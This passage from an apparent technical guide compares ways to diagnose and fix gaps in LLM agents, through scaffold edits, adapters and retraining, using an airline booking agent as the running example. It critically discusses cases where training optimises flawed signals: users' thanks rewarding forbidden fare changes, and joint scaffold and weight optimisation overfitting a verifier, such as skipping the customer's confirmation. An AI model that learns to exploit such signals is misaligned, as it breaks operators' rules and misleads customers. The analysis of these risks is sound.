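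The difficulty has to suit the model, since GRPO provides no training signal on a task that the model always passes or always fails. The environment-writing model is instructed to create scenarios in which the untrained agent succeeds about 30–60% of the time, then run at least 100 attempts and check that scores differ within more than 60% of the groups of attempts.

GRPO then trains one adapter per gap, which also makes forgetting easier to control. But there is no obvious way to use the adapters together, and a single conversation may need several of them. To cancel two flights, for example, the agent may need to read records, check conditions and carry on to the second flight.

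*TRACE* solves this with gates, which are small added components that choose between the adapters. At each adapted layer of the network, a gate reads the model's internal state $h$ and gives each adapter $c$ a weight $p_c(h)$. The layer's original table of weights $W$ then becomes

$$W + \sum_c p_c(h)\,\Delta W_c$$

where $\Delta W_c$ is the change that adapter $c$ makes. The weights $p_c$ add up to 1. During this last stage of training only the gates change, and together they have 491,760 weights, far fewer than a single adapter. An extra term in the training objective discourages the gates from sending everything to one adapter. When the agent is in use, each gate applies only the adapter with the largest weight, and it makes a new choice for every token.

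Keeping the adapters separate improved the results. On *τ²-Bench*, the weaker of the two models that Kang and colleagues tested scored 48.2% with gated adapters, compared with 40.3% with the best single adapter, 39.6% with the four adapters merged mathematically, and 40.9% with one adapter trained on a mixture of all four environments.

The gates may contribute less than this suggests. In an earlier version of *TRACE*, which Kang and colleagues describe in a project post, the base model read each task and assigned it to one adapter. That version reached 47.0%, a difference of two tasks out of the benchmark's 164. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing between separate adapters, and the airline could probably start with the simpler method.

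### What *TRACE* achieved

Kang and colleagues tested *TRACE* on two openly available models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and the stronger Qwen3.6-27B. These are the percentages of tasks that each version solved:

| Method | *τ²-Bench*, weaker model | *τ²-Bench*, stronger model | SWE-bench Verified, weaker model | SWE-bench Verified, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.9 | 50.0 | 26.0 | 68.0 |
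| Reinforcement learning without diagnosis | 37.8 | 53.7 | 32.6 | 70.4 |
| Prompt optimisation | 39.6 | 53.0 | 31.0 | 69.6 |
| Training for one gap | 40.3 | 55.4 | 36.6 | 71.0 |
| *TRACE* | 48.2 | 59.1 | 41.0 | 73.2 |

Reinforcement learning without diagnosis means training directly on the tasks in *τ²-Bench*. For SWE-bench Verified, it means using SWE-RL, a method specialised for software work. All methods that involved training or prompt optimisation had matched budgets.

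For the prompt optimisation row, Kang and colleagues gave the optimiser, GEPA, the descriptions of the gaps that *TRACE* had found. GEPA refined the wording and added it to the agent's instructions. The added text alone produced between a third and just under half of *TRACE*'s gain, depending on the model and benchmark. An operator who can't afford to retrain can therefore still benefit from the diagnosis.

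The results held up when Kang and colleagues repeated the *τ²-Bench* evaluation of the weaker model three times with some randomness in the agent's choices. *TRACE* averaged 46.1% ± 3.2, against 38.0% ± 1.7 for prompt optimisation and 36.4% ± 3.2 for direct reinforcement learning. On the 50 airline tasks alone, the intervals for *TRACE* (44.0% ± 5.0) and prompt optimisation (36.7% ± 2.9) overlap slightly.

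However, the 15-point gain on *τ²-Bench* may overstate what the airline would see with new customers. Kang and colleagues found the gaps by analysing failed *τ²-Bench* trajectories, then measured the improvement on the benchmark's 50 airline and 114 retail tasks. They describe no separate tasks for the diagnosis, so it appears to have used the test tasks. This leaks less than training on the answers would, because the practice tasks were newly generated. But the environment writer saw how the agent failed on the test and may have designed practice for those particular mistakes. The comparison with direct reinforcement learning and GEPA is reasonably fair, because both also worked on the benchmark itself.

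One check on this is to test the trained agent on a different benchmark. Training for *τ²-Bench* alone raised the agent's average score on *ToolSandbox*, which gives partial credit, from 0.411 to 0.482. That is about half the gain when *TRACE* diagnosed and trained it on *ToolSandbox* directly. But the number of perfect scores rose only from 19 to 20 out of 129, so the agent got closer to the right behaviour without completing many more tasks.

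In the software experiment, Kang and colleagues did all the diagnosis and training on SWE-smith, a collection of problems that doesn't overlap with SWE-bench Verified. The weaker model's gain of 15 points, or 75 problems, is therefore better evidence that the method works on unseen tasks.

OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500, have tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. These faults affect a model both before and after *TRACE*, so they cast more doubt on the scores than on the gains. They also undermine the comparison with other companies' models. Kang and colleagues compare their 73.2% with the 72.8% of OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on the public leaderboard, a difference of two problems.

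The evidence is less clear on how much of the gain came from finding the right gaps. On *τ²-Bench*, the best single adapter scored 40.3% and Agent World Model, a method that trains on general tool-use environments, scored 38.4%, a difference of three tasks. A better test would be to train four adapters on capabilities that the analysis rejected and compare their results with those of the adapters trained on the capabilities it selected.

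Kang and colleagues also repeated the analysis ten times. Three gaps (structured records, completing every step and checking conditions) came up in all ten runs, and a fourth, tool arguments, came up in eight. Other candidates, such as numerical reasoning, appeared much less often. The four gaps are therefore unlikely to be a chance result of a single run, but they could still be wrong, because a reviewer with a consistent bias would repeat the same mistake in every run.

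### Comparing with another model

A reviewer can make up for the lack of successes by using those of a different model. *SKILLMENTOR* (Bao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this to find "blind spots", recurrent failures that a written skill can reduce. Its mentor, a small model trained as a reviewer, explores the agent's tools and invents eight test tasks at a time. The agent and a stronger reference model both attempt each task, and a blind spot is likely where the reference model does much better.

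This comparison also filters out some other causes of failure. If a tool is broken or a task is impossible, both models will fail and the gap will be close to zero. But the gap is also close to zero when both models lack the same skill, so the comparison misses skills that the reference model lacks too. And because a language model judges the attempts, the gap includes the judge's mistakes. The choice of judge made only a modest difference to the agent's final accuracy, which ranged from 33.8% to 36.1% across four judges.

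The mentor takes the task with the largest gap, writes a skill for it and has the agent try again. It keeps the skill only if the agent's score rises by more than 0.5. As skills accumulated over the first 50 steps of training, the average gap fell from 0.48 to 0.17, so a diagnosis soon goes out of date once the operator acts on it.

The gaps a review finds are also specific to the model reviewed. Bao and colleagues' 4-billion-weight agent needed 42 skills on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, while a 9-billion-weight agent from the same family needed 29. The smaller agent scored 35.1% with its own skills but 31.3% with the larger agent's, which didn't cover weaknesses that only the smaller agent had shown. An airline that switches to a cheaper model should therefore repeat the review.

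Dong and colleagues gave the same tasks to nine models with between 4 billion and 284 billion weights. The models worked in 557 simulated services, where the researchers had replaced some tool responses with realistic errors. The analyst model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared a success and a failure on the same task, which controls for the task's difficulty but not for differences in capability between the models. The analyst and an automatic verifier both judged each attempt, and the researchers discarded any case where the two disagreed.

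For each failure, the analyst identifies the first mistake, so that the scaffold can restore the service to its state just before that point. Qwen3-8B, the model being trained, then continues from there with written advice. If the verifier accepts the result, the corrected attempt becomes a training example, with the advice removed. When Dong and colleagues left these examples out, the score on a version of *τ²-Bench* with added errors fell from 45.9% to 41.3%, a larger drop than for any other component they removed.

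### Testing a diagnosis by running the task again

If a diagnosis is correct, the agent should succeed once the supposed cause is gone. Deng and colleagues base their method on this prediction. After a failure, the model lists possible causes, proposes several small changes to its written skills, and marks which causes each change would address. All causes start with equal weight, and the method picks the change that addresses the causes with the greatest total weight.

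In the household example, the two suspected causes were the wrong object and the missing step, each with a weight of 0.5. An instruction to pick up the mug before cooling it addressed both. The agent tried again with this instruction and succeeded.

If the second attempt fails, the new trajectory may expose other causes. The method divides the weight that the failed change covered among these new causes, keeps the old weight of any cause that persists, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the failed change covered two causes weighted 0.5 each, and the next attempt shows one of them again along with a new one. The old cause keeps its 0.5 and the new one gets 1, which rescale to one third and two thirds, so the next change will concentrate on the new cause.

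Deng and colleagues tested three small models on ALFWorld, the set of household tasks, and on TextCraft, in which the agent follows crafting recipes. Their method had the highest final success rate in all six combinations of model and benchmark. Its average lead was 3.7 points over a simpler approach in which the model wrote one correction after each failure. More than half of that lead comes from Qwen2.5-3B on TextCraft, where their method scored 29.4% and the simpler approach scored 17.5%. In the other five combinations, the average lead was about two points.

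Qwen2.5-3B solved 22.6% of the ALFWorld tasks without repair, 53.3% after up to seven rounds of simple corrections, and 54.7% with the full method. Rerunning the task after a correction seems to matter much more than carefully tracking the possible causes.

A successful second attempt is limited evidence that the diagnosis was right. Any change to the prompt can alter what a model does, and seven rounds give the agent seven more chances to succeed by luck. An operator could control for this by also running the task with an irrelevant note of the same length. If that note works nearly as well, the diagnosis explains little of the improvement. The correction should also help on other tasks of the same kind. If it doesn't, it may only be a hint for the original task.

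### When a model can review itself

Research from 2023 found that language models correct their own reasoning poorly without outside feedback. This is a reason for caution about using the same model as agent and reviewer, though doing so would be inexpensive and convenient. Dong and colleagues' explanation for agents is that a critique from the model that failed is only as good as that model's understanding of the situation. If a tool returns a wrong answer in the right format, nothing in the context contradicts the failed plan, so the critique tends to repeat that plan.

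They support this with results for two methods based on self-written advice. On VitaBench, a demanding set of long tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 11.4% on its own, 6.8% with Reflexion and 7.3% with ExpeL, which retrieves lessons from earlier tasks. But Reflexion raised the model's scores on the other four benchmarks, for example from 26.2% to 34.5% on τ²-Bench. ExpeL raised scores on two of the five benchmarks and lowered them on three. Many of the comparison scores come from other papers, so small differences mean little, but self-review evidently helps on some tasks.

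Training a model to correct itself doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Agent-R (2025) trains a model on attempts in which the model found its own mistake and recovered. When Dong and colleagues reproduced it with Qwen3-8B, the trained model averaged 40.1% over the five benchmarks, compared with 40.2% for the untrained model. They had no official version of Agent-R at this size to test, so a better reproduction might have scored higher.

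Self-review works better when something outside the model tests its conclusions. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the same frozen model performed tasks in a simulated household and diagnosed its own failures. The models had at most about 4 billion weights, yet they completed many tasks they had first failed, because the simulation showed whether each correction had worked. A wrong diagnosis used up one more attempt but did no lasting damage.

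Bao and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of reviewers. The agent in each case was Qwen3.5-4B, working on AppWorld with its weights frozen.

| Reviewer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| The same model, using *Reflexion* | 26.0% |
| The same model as an untrained mentor | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash as an untrained mentor | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash as an untrained mentor | 33.5% |
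| The same model after training as a mentor | 35.1% |

The agent gained about five points when it acted as its own mentor and about nine when a much larger model reviewed it. It gained slightly more when the mentor was the small model trained specifically to diagnose failures, and the order was the same for the two other agents tested. A stronger model took part in training this mentor, but the mentor could then work alone, which would suit an operator who doesn't want to send customer records to another company.

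A weak model probably shouldn't be the only reviewer. Dong and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the analyst because they considered Qwen3-8B "not reliable enough", although they still used Qwen3-8B to produce all the training examples. Yang and colleagues' experiment with self-revised skills also supports this, since the weakest model stayed below its starting score when it had no guidance. The airline could reasonably have a stronger model propose the causes and use a simulated booking system to test them.

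None of this helps with failures that nobody has noticed. A passenger who gets a flight change that the fare forbids has no reason to complain, and the agent will record the conversation as a success. Reviewing complaints would find many wrongly refused passengers but almost none of the forbidden changes to basic economy tickets. The airline has to check a random sample of completed bookings against its fare rules to find those.

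## Deciding whether to retrain, and when

The airline's review has found a real gap in its agent, which changes and cancels bookings without first checking the conditions. A rewritten note hasn't fixed this. Training would probably help, but it may still cost more than it saves. The airline has to estimate both amounts, and it needs a trigger for retraining so that it doesn't have to reargue the decision each time.

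### What retraining has to earn

Take some invented figures. The agent handles 2,000 tasks a day, and the gap affects 10% of them. The airline expects training to lower the failure rate on those tasks by 25 percentage points, each avoided failure saves $2, and the new weights will stay in use for 60 days. The benefit is

$$2{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.25 \times \$2 \times 60 = \$6{,}000$$

Retraining costs $1,500 for the practice environment and the training, $1,000 for testing, and $800 for regressions that the tests miss and that take a few days to fix. The total is $3,300, so retraining comes out $2,700 ahead.

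The benefit is $100 a day, so the airline needs 33 days of use to break even. If a better base model arrives after 20 days and the airline switches to it, the benefit is only $2,000 and retraining loses $1,300. An even chance of this would lower the expected benefit to $4,000, which still covers the cost. Retraining stops being worthwhile once the chance passes about two in three. The loss may be smaller if the new model has the same gap, because the airline can then reuse the practice environment and the tests.

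The calculation should count only what training adds beyond the best cheaper fix. In Kang and colleagues' tests, describing the gaps in the prompt produced between a third and just under half of the gain from training. If such a description worked as well for the airline, training would add $3,000 to $4,000, which is roughly what it costs.

Regressions can also do more than $800 of damage. If retraining raises the failure rate by 2.8 percentage points on the 1,800 daily tasks that the gap doesn't affect, and the increase persists, the agent will make 50 new mistakes a day, as many as it has learned to avoid. A test on a few hundred tasks could easily miss an increase of that size.

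Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the same trade-off for a whole series of decisions. In slightly simplified notation, the total cost over $T$ periods is

$$C = eN\left(\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks in each period, $e$ the cost of a failure, $R$ the number of times the operator retrains, $c$ the price of retraining once, and $\text{err}_t$ the failure rate of the model in use during period $t$. The ratio $\alpha$ converts the price of retraining into failures. For the airline, with one-day periods, $\alpha$ is 3,300/4,000, or 0.825, so retraining costs as much as failing 82.5% of one day's tasks. Training lowers the overall failure rate by 2.5 percentage points, and 0.825/0.025 again gives 33 days.

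Someone still has to decide how many errors count as equal to a given amount of training. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives the example of an administrator who treats five seconds of training as equivalent to 150 wrong predictions. For an airline, the cost of a failure is the hardest number to estimate, because a wrongly refused passenger may book elsewhere next time.

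### Five triggers and their mistakes

Operators don't want to repeat this calculation every day, so they use simpler signals to decide when to start a retraining run. Each signal can trigger an unnecessary run or fail to trigger a necessary one.

| Trigger | Retrains needlessly when | Waits too long when |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | No costly gap has appeared | A costly gap appears just after a run |
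| A count of failures or records | Traffic grows, or a broken tool causes the failures | Failures are rare but expensive |
| A measured decline | The change doesn't affect what customers ask for | The agent has had the gap from the start |
| A halt in progress from scaffold changes | The reviewer has run out of ideas | Tiny scaffold gains keep coming |
| An idle machine | There is spare time but little to fix | The service is always busy |

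Retraining on fixed dates is easy to plan around, but it leaves gaps open between runs. If the airline retrains once a month, a gap that appears at a random moment stays open for 15 days on average, which costs $1,500 at $100 a day. Retraining every week would shorten the delay but quadruple the number of runs. It is better to schedule the review, which is cheap, for a fixed date and then retrain only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

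Failure counts are useful as a minimum, since training on too few trajectories is unstable, but they are a poor measure of harm. An airline that doubles its traffic reaches 500 failures in half the time, even though its agent is no worse.

Research on retraining conventional models has focused on measured decline. For example, a fraud detector gets worse as fraudsters change their methods, and the usual remedy is to retrain it when a statistical test detects a shift in the data or in the error rate. According to Regol and colleagues, such tests work well when retraining is cheap but trigger it far too often when it is expensive, because they don't factor in the cost. An operator can make the test stricter, but it is hard to know how strict it should be for a given cost.

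Some shifts also don't matter to the people using the model. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis describe a firm that predicts house prices for customers who ask only about mansions. If the price of studio apartments changes, a test on all the market data will detect a shift, but retraining will hardly improve the answers customers receive. Their method, CARA, therefore gives more weight to errors on cases that resemble recent requests. It also subtracts the errors the model would have made on the same requests with the old data. Without that correction, the firm might retrain because its customers had started asking harder questions, even though retraining would produce the same model.

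One version of CARA retrains when the current loss passes a threshold. Another retrains when the total loss since the last training passes a threshold, so it can catch a small loss that persists. The airline would take 33 days to lose $3,300, which is as much as retraining costs, so it should retrain sooner if it knows on the first day that the gap will last.

Regol and colleagues go further and forecast how well both the present model and a retrained one will perform. They fit a simple regression to the results of earlier models, usually no more than 10 to 20, and account for the forecast's uncertainty when deciding whether to retrain. The method consistently beat existing ones on seven datasets, two of them synthetic. However, all the tasks were classification, and an airline considering its first adapter has no series of earlier models to forecast from.

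An upper limit on how fast newer data can improve the model is sometimes enough to rule out retraining. Suppose each month of newer data would improve the airline's model by at most 0.05 points. Retraining in the sixth month of a year would then lower the failure rate by at most 0.3 points for the remaining seven months, including the sixth. That would avoid at most 1,260 failures and save at most $2,520. No other month allows a larger saving, and retraining costs $3,300, so the airline shouldn't retrain just to use newer data at any point in the year.

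The airline's agent, though, has ignored fare conditions since the first day, so its failure rate can stay steady while the gap costs $100 a day. Practice aimed at the gap can help even if the customers and the data haven't changed. For an agent like this one, the cost of the present failures is a better trigger for retraining than a change in their rate.

### Writing skills at once and training later

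In Xia and colleagues' system, written skills take effect immediately, but training starts only when there are enough trajectories and the user is away, because loading new weights briefly interrupts the agent. If the user returns during a run, the trainer saves its progress and resumes in the next quiet period. An airline's agent that answers customers day and night would never be idle, but the airline could load the new weights on one server at a time.

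Neither condition depends on how serious the failures are. The system will train on whatever has accumulated, even if a skill has already dealt with most of the problem.

The trainer also discards every trajectory from before the latest change to the skill library, so that it doesn't correct the weights for faults that a new skill has already fixed. This rule can leave too few trajectories to train on. If the library changes after every 30 trajectories and a training run needs 50, the run never starts. The rule also discards trajectories that are still valid. The agent retrieves only the skills relevant to a task, so a new skill about backups doesn't change how it answers a question about naming conventions. An operator could instead discard only the trajectories that the new skill would have affected.

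Xia and colleagues tested the system on a simulation of office work. Part I has 346 questions over 30 simulated days, and its file tasks involve many connected steps. Part II has 588 questions over 14 days, and its file tasks mostly apply fixed rules, such as a date format. A file task counts as complete only if the result passes every automatic check.

| Model | Part I accuracy | Part I file tasks completed | Part II accuracy | Part II file tasks completed |
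|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with skills | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with skills and training | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with skills | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |

In Part I, skills helped Kimi-K2.5 answer more questions but not complete more files, while training raised its completion rate about eightfold. Xia and colleagues conclude that agents need training, not just skills, to finish whole tasks. Their table supports this only for Kimi-K2.5 on Part I. GPT-5.2 completed slightly more Part I files with skills than without, and in Part II skills nearly doubled Kimi-K2.5's completion rate.

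They trained only Kimi-K2.5 and never trained it without skills, so the results don't show how much of the last gain depends on combining training with skills. They also wrote the benchmark and acknowledge that gains of this size may not carry over to real work. After training, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell slightly as its behaviour shifted towards file work, a regression of the kind the break-even rule has to include.

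The comparison omits two alternatives to retraining that could cost less. A program could catch many of the failures, such as a missing backup or a missing field, before the agent saves the file. An operator could also switch models, since GPT-5.2 with no skills or training matched the trained Kimi-K2.5 on Part I accuracy and beat it in Part II. Whether switching costs less depends on the price per request and the number of requests.

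### Letting a reviewer choose between scaffold and weights

In Hebbar and colleagues' system, the reviewer (Claude Sonnet 4.6) decides after each round whether to rewrite the scaffold or train the agent's model, gpt-oss-120b. It also picks the training method. In all three published experiments, it trained the model only after gains from rewriting the scaffold had stalled.

| Task | Start | Best with scaffold changes | After training as well | Previous best |
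|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese criminal charges (LawBench), accuracy | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Code for a graphics processor, speed score | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Filling in gene-activity data, quality score | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

Hebbar and colleagues claim that training builds an intuition for the domain that "no prompt or scaffold can instil". The experiments don't establish this, because no run used training without scaffold work first. Nor did any run continue the scaffold search instead of training for the same length of time, so some of the later gain may come from the extra attempts.

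On LawBench, the scaffold search produced a conventional text classifier, a program that learns from 5,332 training cases which short sequences of characters go with each charge. Training then rewarded the model for writing better scripts of this kind. The model may therefore have improved at programming rather than law, although Hebbar and colleagues also credit it with learning finer distinctions between kinds of theft and assault. The 70.1% is weak evidence in any case, because the training reward came from the 913 test cases. The scaffold search also used results from the evaluation cases, so the 50.0% is probably too high as well.

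The gene-activity result is the clearest counterexample to the claim. Measurements of single cells record many active genes as zero, and the task is to estimate the true counts. The first trained version of the model added two lines of code that round the estimates to whole numbers no lower than zero, which raised the score from 0.241 to 0.289. The scaffold search had missed this change, but a programmer could put the same two lines into the scaffold and keep the original weights.

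The graphics-processor task is better evidence for training. Scaffold changes made the code only 1.14 times as fast as the starting version, and it ran in 12,483 microseconds. After training, it ran in 1,017 microseconds, and the model used programming patterns it had never produced before. However, a stronger model might have written the same code without training. The finished code runs without the model, so the operator can benefit from the training without keeping the trained weights in service.

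The rounding code also shows that a stall is a weak trigger for retraining. The scaffold search had stopped finding improvements while a two-line improvement was still available. Before paying for training, an operator should give the stalled problem to a different reviewer, which costs much less.

### Two optimisers and one verifier

Hebbar and colleagues warn that alternating between scaffold changes and training can reach a point where neither raises the verifier's score any further, but the agent performs badly as soon as the scaffold or the weights change. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The usual worry is that one process will learn to exploit the measure, but here two processes optimise the same verifier's score. The scaffold search favours scaffolds that suit the current weights, and training then fits the weights to the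 chosen scaffold, including its flaws.

The airline could run into this because its verifier checks only the final booking. The scaffold search might remove the step in which the agent asks the customer for a "yes", because shorter conversations go wrong less often. Training with that scaffold would then make the model less inclined to ask. If the airline later restores the step, the model will have learned to skip it. Hebbar and colleagues report no experiment that tests for this effect, so its size is unknown.

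### Choosing by the kind of failure

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RSIFlow*, don't always start with the scaffold. Their reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the trajectories and picks one of three responses:

- If one output has a fault that the feedback identifies, have the agent revise that output.
- If the agent keeps making the same error in format or procedure, change the scaffold.
- If the agent keeps lacking a capability and there are suitable training examples, retrain it.

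The reviewer also weighs the expected benefit against the cost and prefers the smallest change that could work. For the airline, a wrong total in one reply calls for a correction, and repeated replies in the wrong format call for a scaffold change. If the agent ignores fare conditions it has been given, that is a reason to train.

The experiments cover programming, tool use and questions that require searching for information. They include a version that could change only the weights, which Hebbar and colleagues' experiments lacked. These are the scores for the smaller of the two agents, built on Qwen3-4B:

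| What the reviewer could change | Programming | Tool use | Search questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.3 | 29.7 | 34.5 | 37.5 |
| Weights only | 50.3 | 32.2 | 44.7 | 42.4 |
| Outputs only | 52.3 | 30.7 | 52.6 | 45.2 |
| Scaffold only | 63.4 | 32.9 | 44.9 | 47.1 |
| Any of the three | 67.3 | 33.6 | 52.7 | 51.2 |

Scaffold changes alone gained about twice as much as training alone. The free choice did best and also beat Zhang and colleagues' run of *SIA*, which scored 45.2 with this model. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the free choice scored 60.0 and *SIA* scored 56.0.

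But the free choice had an advantage unrelated to learning. In the main run, the reviewer changed the scaffold twice, retrained the model twice, and in the fifth round chose to revise outputs, which let the agent revise each answer one extra time during the final test. Before that round, the average was 47.1, the same as with five rounds of scaffold changes alone. So for this agent, the two training runs gave no clear advantage over further scaffold changes.

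Zhang and colleagues also used a very lenient rule for accepting changes. They accepted the first valid change that raised the score on a batch of 600 training tasks by any amount. The first scaffold change raised the number of successes from 106 to 148, fixing 54 tasks and breaking 12. The second retraining raised it from 159 to 160, fixing 23 and breaking 22, which could easily happen by chance alone. At the airline, one extra success in 600 tasks would be worth about $7 a day, or $400 over 60 days, against a cost of $3,300.

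The average on the separate benchmarks rose by 7.4 points after the first retraining and by 1.7 after the second, so training may have helped more than the batches suggest. But that average starts at 32.2 after the first scaffold change, below the untouched agent's 37.5 in the table. Either that change made the agent worse on the benchmarks or the two scores aren't comparable. Either way, the gain over the untouched agent is about 14 points, not the 19 that Zhang and colleagues count from the first round to the last.

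The reviewer keeps notes on which changes worked and under what conditions, and without these notes the average fell from 51.2 to 45.5. An airline should probably keep a similar record of the expected and actual benefit of each retraining, to improve its next estimate.

### Training both together

In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) alternate between the two kinds of change throughout training. Their agent repairs software and runs on Qwen3.5-9B. As GRPO trains the weights, a stronger model reads the new trajectories and proposes tools and "hooks" (code that shows the agent a message at certain moments). Another model writes temporary skills that help the agent during training and are removed before the final test.

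A proposed scaffold change has to raise either the pass rate or the "trainable rate" without lowering the other. The trainable rate is the share of attempts that GRPO can learn from, which excludes groups of attempts with identical scores. In one case, a reminder to review the work raised the pass rate by 2.7% in relative terms but lowered the trainable rate by 7.0%, so the system rejected it. An operator with no plans to train would have been right to keep the reminder, since a scaffold that is good for deployment can be worse for training.

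The untrained model solved an average of 31.1% of tasks across three benchmarks, and ordinary GRPO raised this to 35.3%. The full method reached 44.9%, compared with 41.7% when all of the scaffold search came before training, with the same temporary skills. One reason to keep adapting the scaffold is that training can introduce bad habits. With the first evolved scaffold held fixed, the number of tests the agent ran per attempt fell from 2.8 early in the first half of training to 1.2 early in the second half. After the next scaffold change, the tool that prepares a repair automatically ran related tests.

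Tang and colleagues also swapped the parts afterwards, which separates the weights' effect from the scaffold's. Both sets of weights in this comparison were trained with the help of temporary skills.

| | Tested with the original scaffold | Tested with the evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained with the original scaffold | 38.3% | 41.5% |
| Weights trained while the scaffold evolved | 39.1% | 44.9% |

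With the original scaffold, the two sets of weights score nearly the same. With the evolved scaffold, the weights that trained alongside it score more than three points higher. The evolved scaffold helps either way, but it helps more when the model was trained with it. The jointly trained model also shows a mild form of the dependence that Hebbar and colleagues warn about, since it loses 4.7 to 7.7 points, depending on the benchmark, when the evolved scaffold is removed. An airline that retrains should do so with the scaffold it intends to use, and retest the two together whenever it changes either one.

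The comparison doesn't include the untrained model with the evolved scaffold, so it can't show how much the scaffold would have helped without any training. Tang and colleagues trained each version only once, so their confidence intervals account for differences between tasks but not for random variation between training runs. That variation matters most where the differences between versions are small.

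The full method needed 18,056 attempts at tasks, compared with 16,928 for ordinary GRPO, and it also needed stronger models to write the skills and tools. Some of this work only has to be done once. When Tang and colleagues started a new training run from the original weights with the finished scaffold already in place, the result was 44.7%, almost as good as before, without a new scaffold search. They tried this only with the same base model. If it also works with a different one, an airline whose base model is replaced after 20 days would lose the trained weights but could reuse the scaffold.

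## Where the training material comes from

To retrain its agent, the airline needs either examples for the agent to imitate or scored practice. It can get these from passengers' reactions, successful or corrected attempts, text the model writes for itself, or a stronger model's answers. None of these measures good work exactly, and training pushes the model towards whatever they do measure.

### Users' reactions

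User reactions take almost no effort to collect, but they measure how satisfied users are given what those users know. Passengers welcome changes that the fare rule forbids and complain about correct refusals, so training on their reactions would teach the agent to break the rule more often.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a small model learns from its users every night. The agent, a model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights, attempted 30 tasks each simulated day. A judge chose which attempts to learn from, and the system trained an adapter on them overnight. The study included 127 such runs, lasting from two weeks to a year. One judge was a separate model that read the user's request and reaction but never the agent's work. On *τ²-Bench*, the simulated customer sees the conversation but not the booking database. This judge interpreted the customers'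 reactions correctly there, but 80% of the attempts it selected were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. A better judge of reactions wouldn't have helped, because the customers didn't know anything was wrong.

Politeness causes trouble even when users know the outcome, as they did in Kongsilp's simulated online shop. When users gave warm thanks for a failed attempt, the first version of the judge treated it as full praise, with a confidence above 0.9. The second version was trained on many more examples of polite dissatisfaction, but it still counted it as success when users politely gave up, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes for two weeks, then slowly declined because clear verdicts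 were scarce. Five runs of a very small model are limited evidence of how often these results would occur. Users also can't always tell whether an attempt succeeded; an airline's passengers, for example, can't see its fare rules being broken.

Reducing a reaction to a yes or no also discards most of what the user wrote. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the whole message. They show the model the user's next message and recalculate how probable each token of its original answer would have been. The credit for token $y_i$ is

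$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability, $x$ the conversation so far, $o$ the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ the answer up to that point. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a whole sentence and complains. With the complaint in view, the extra words become less probable. If a word's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2, its credit is about −1.1, and training makes that word less likely next time. Nobody has to label anything.

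Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures, mostly by one to three points. Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers the model's answers, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The method works best when the user's next message contains information the model lacked. Another 6,000 conversations in the same collection had no follow-up message, so the models could not learn from them. If a customer thanked the model for a forbidden flight change, the change would probably look more likely in hindsight, so the airline's problem would remain.

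### Cursor's training from live use

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains two of its models on what users do with the models' output. The figures below are the company's own, and its posts give no sample sizes or margins of error.

The simpler case is Cursor Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, puts the volume at more than 400 million requests a day and explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

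$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and possible jumps to other places in the code.

This kind of training needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases new versions often. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

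Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor, March 2026) describes a similar cycle. The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns their responses into rewards and updates all the weights. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if it finds no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

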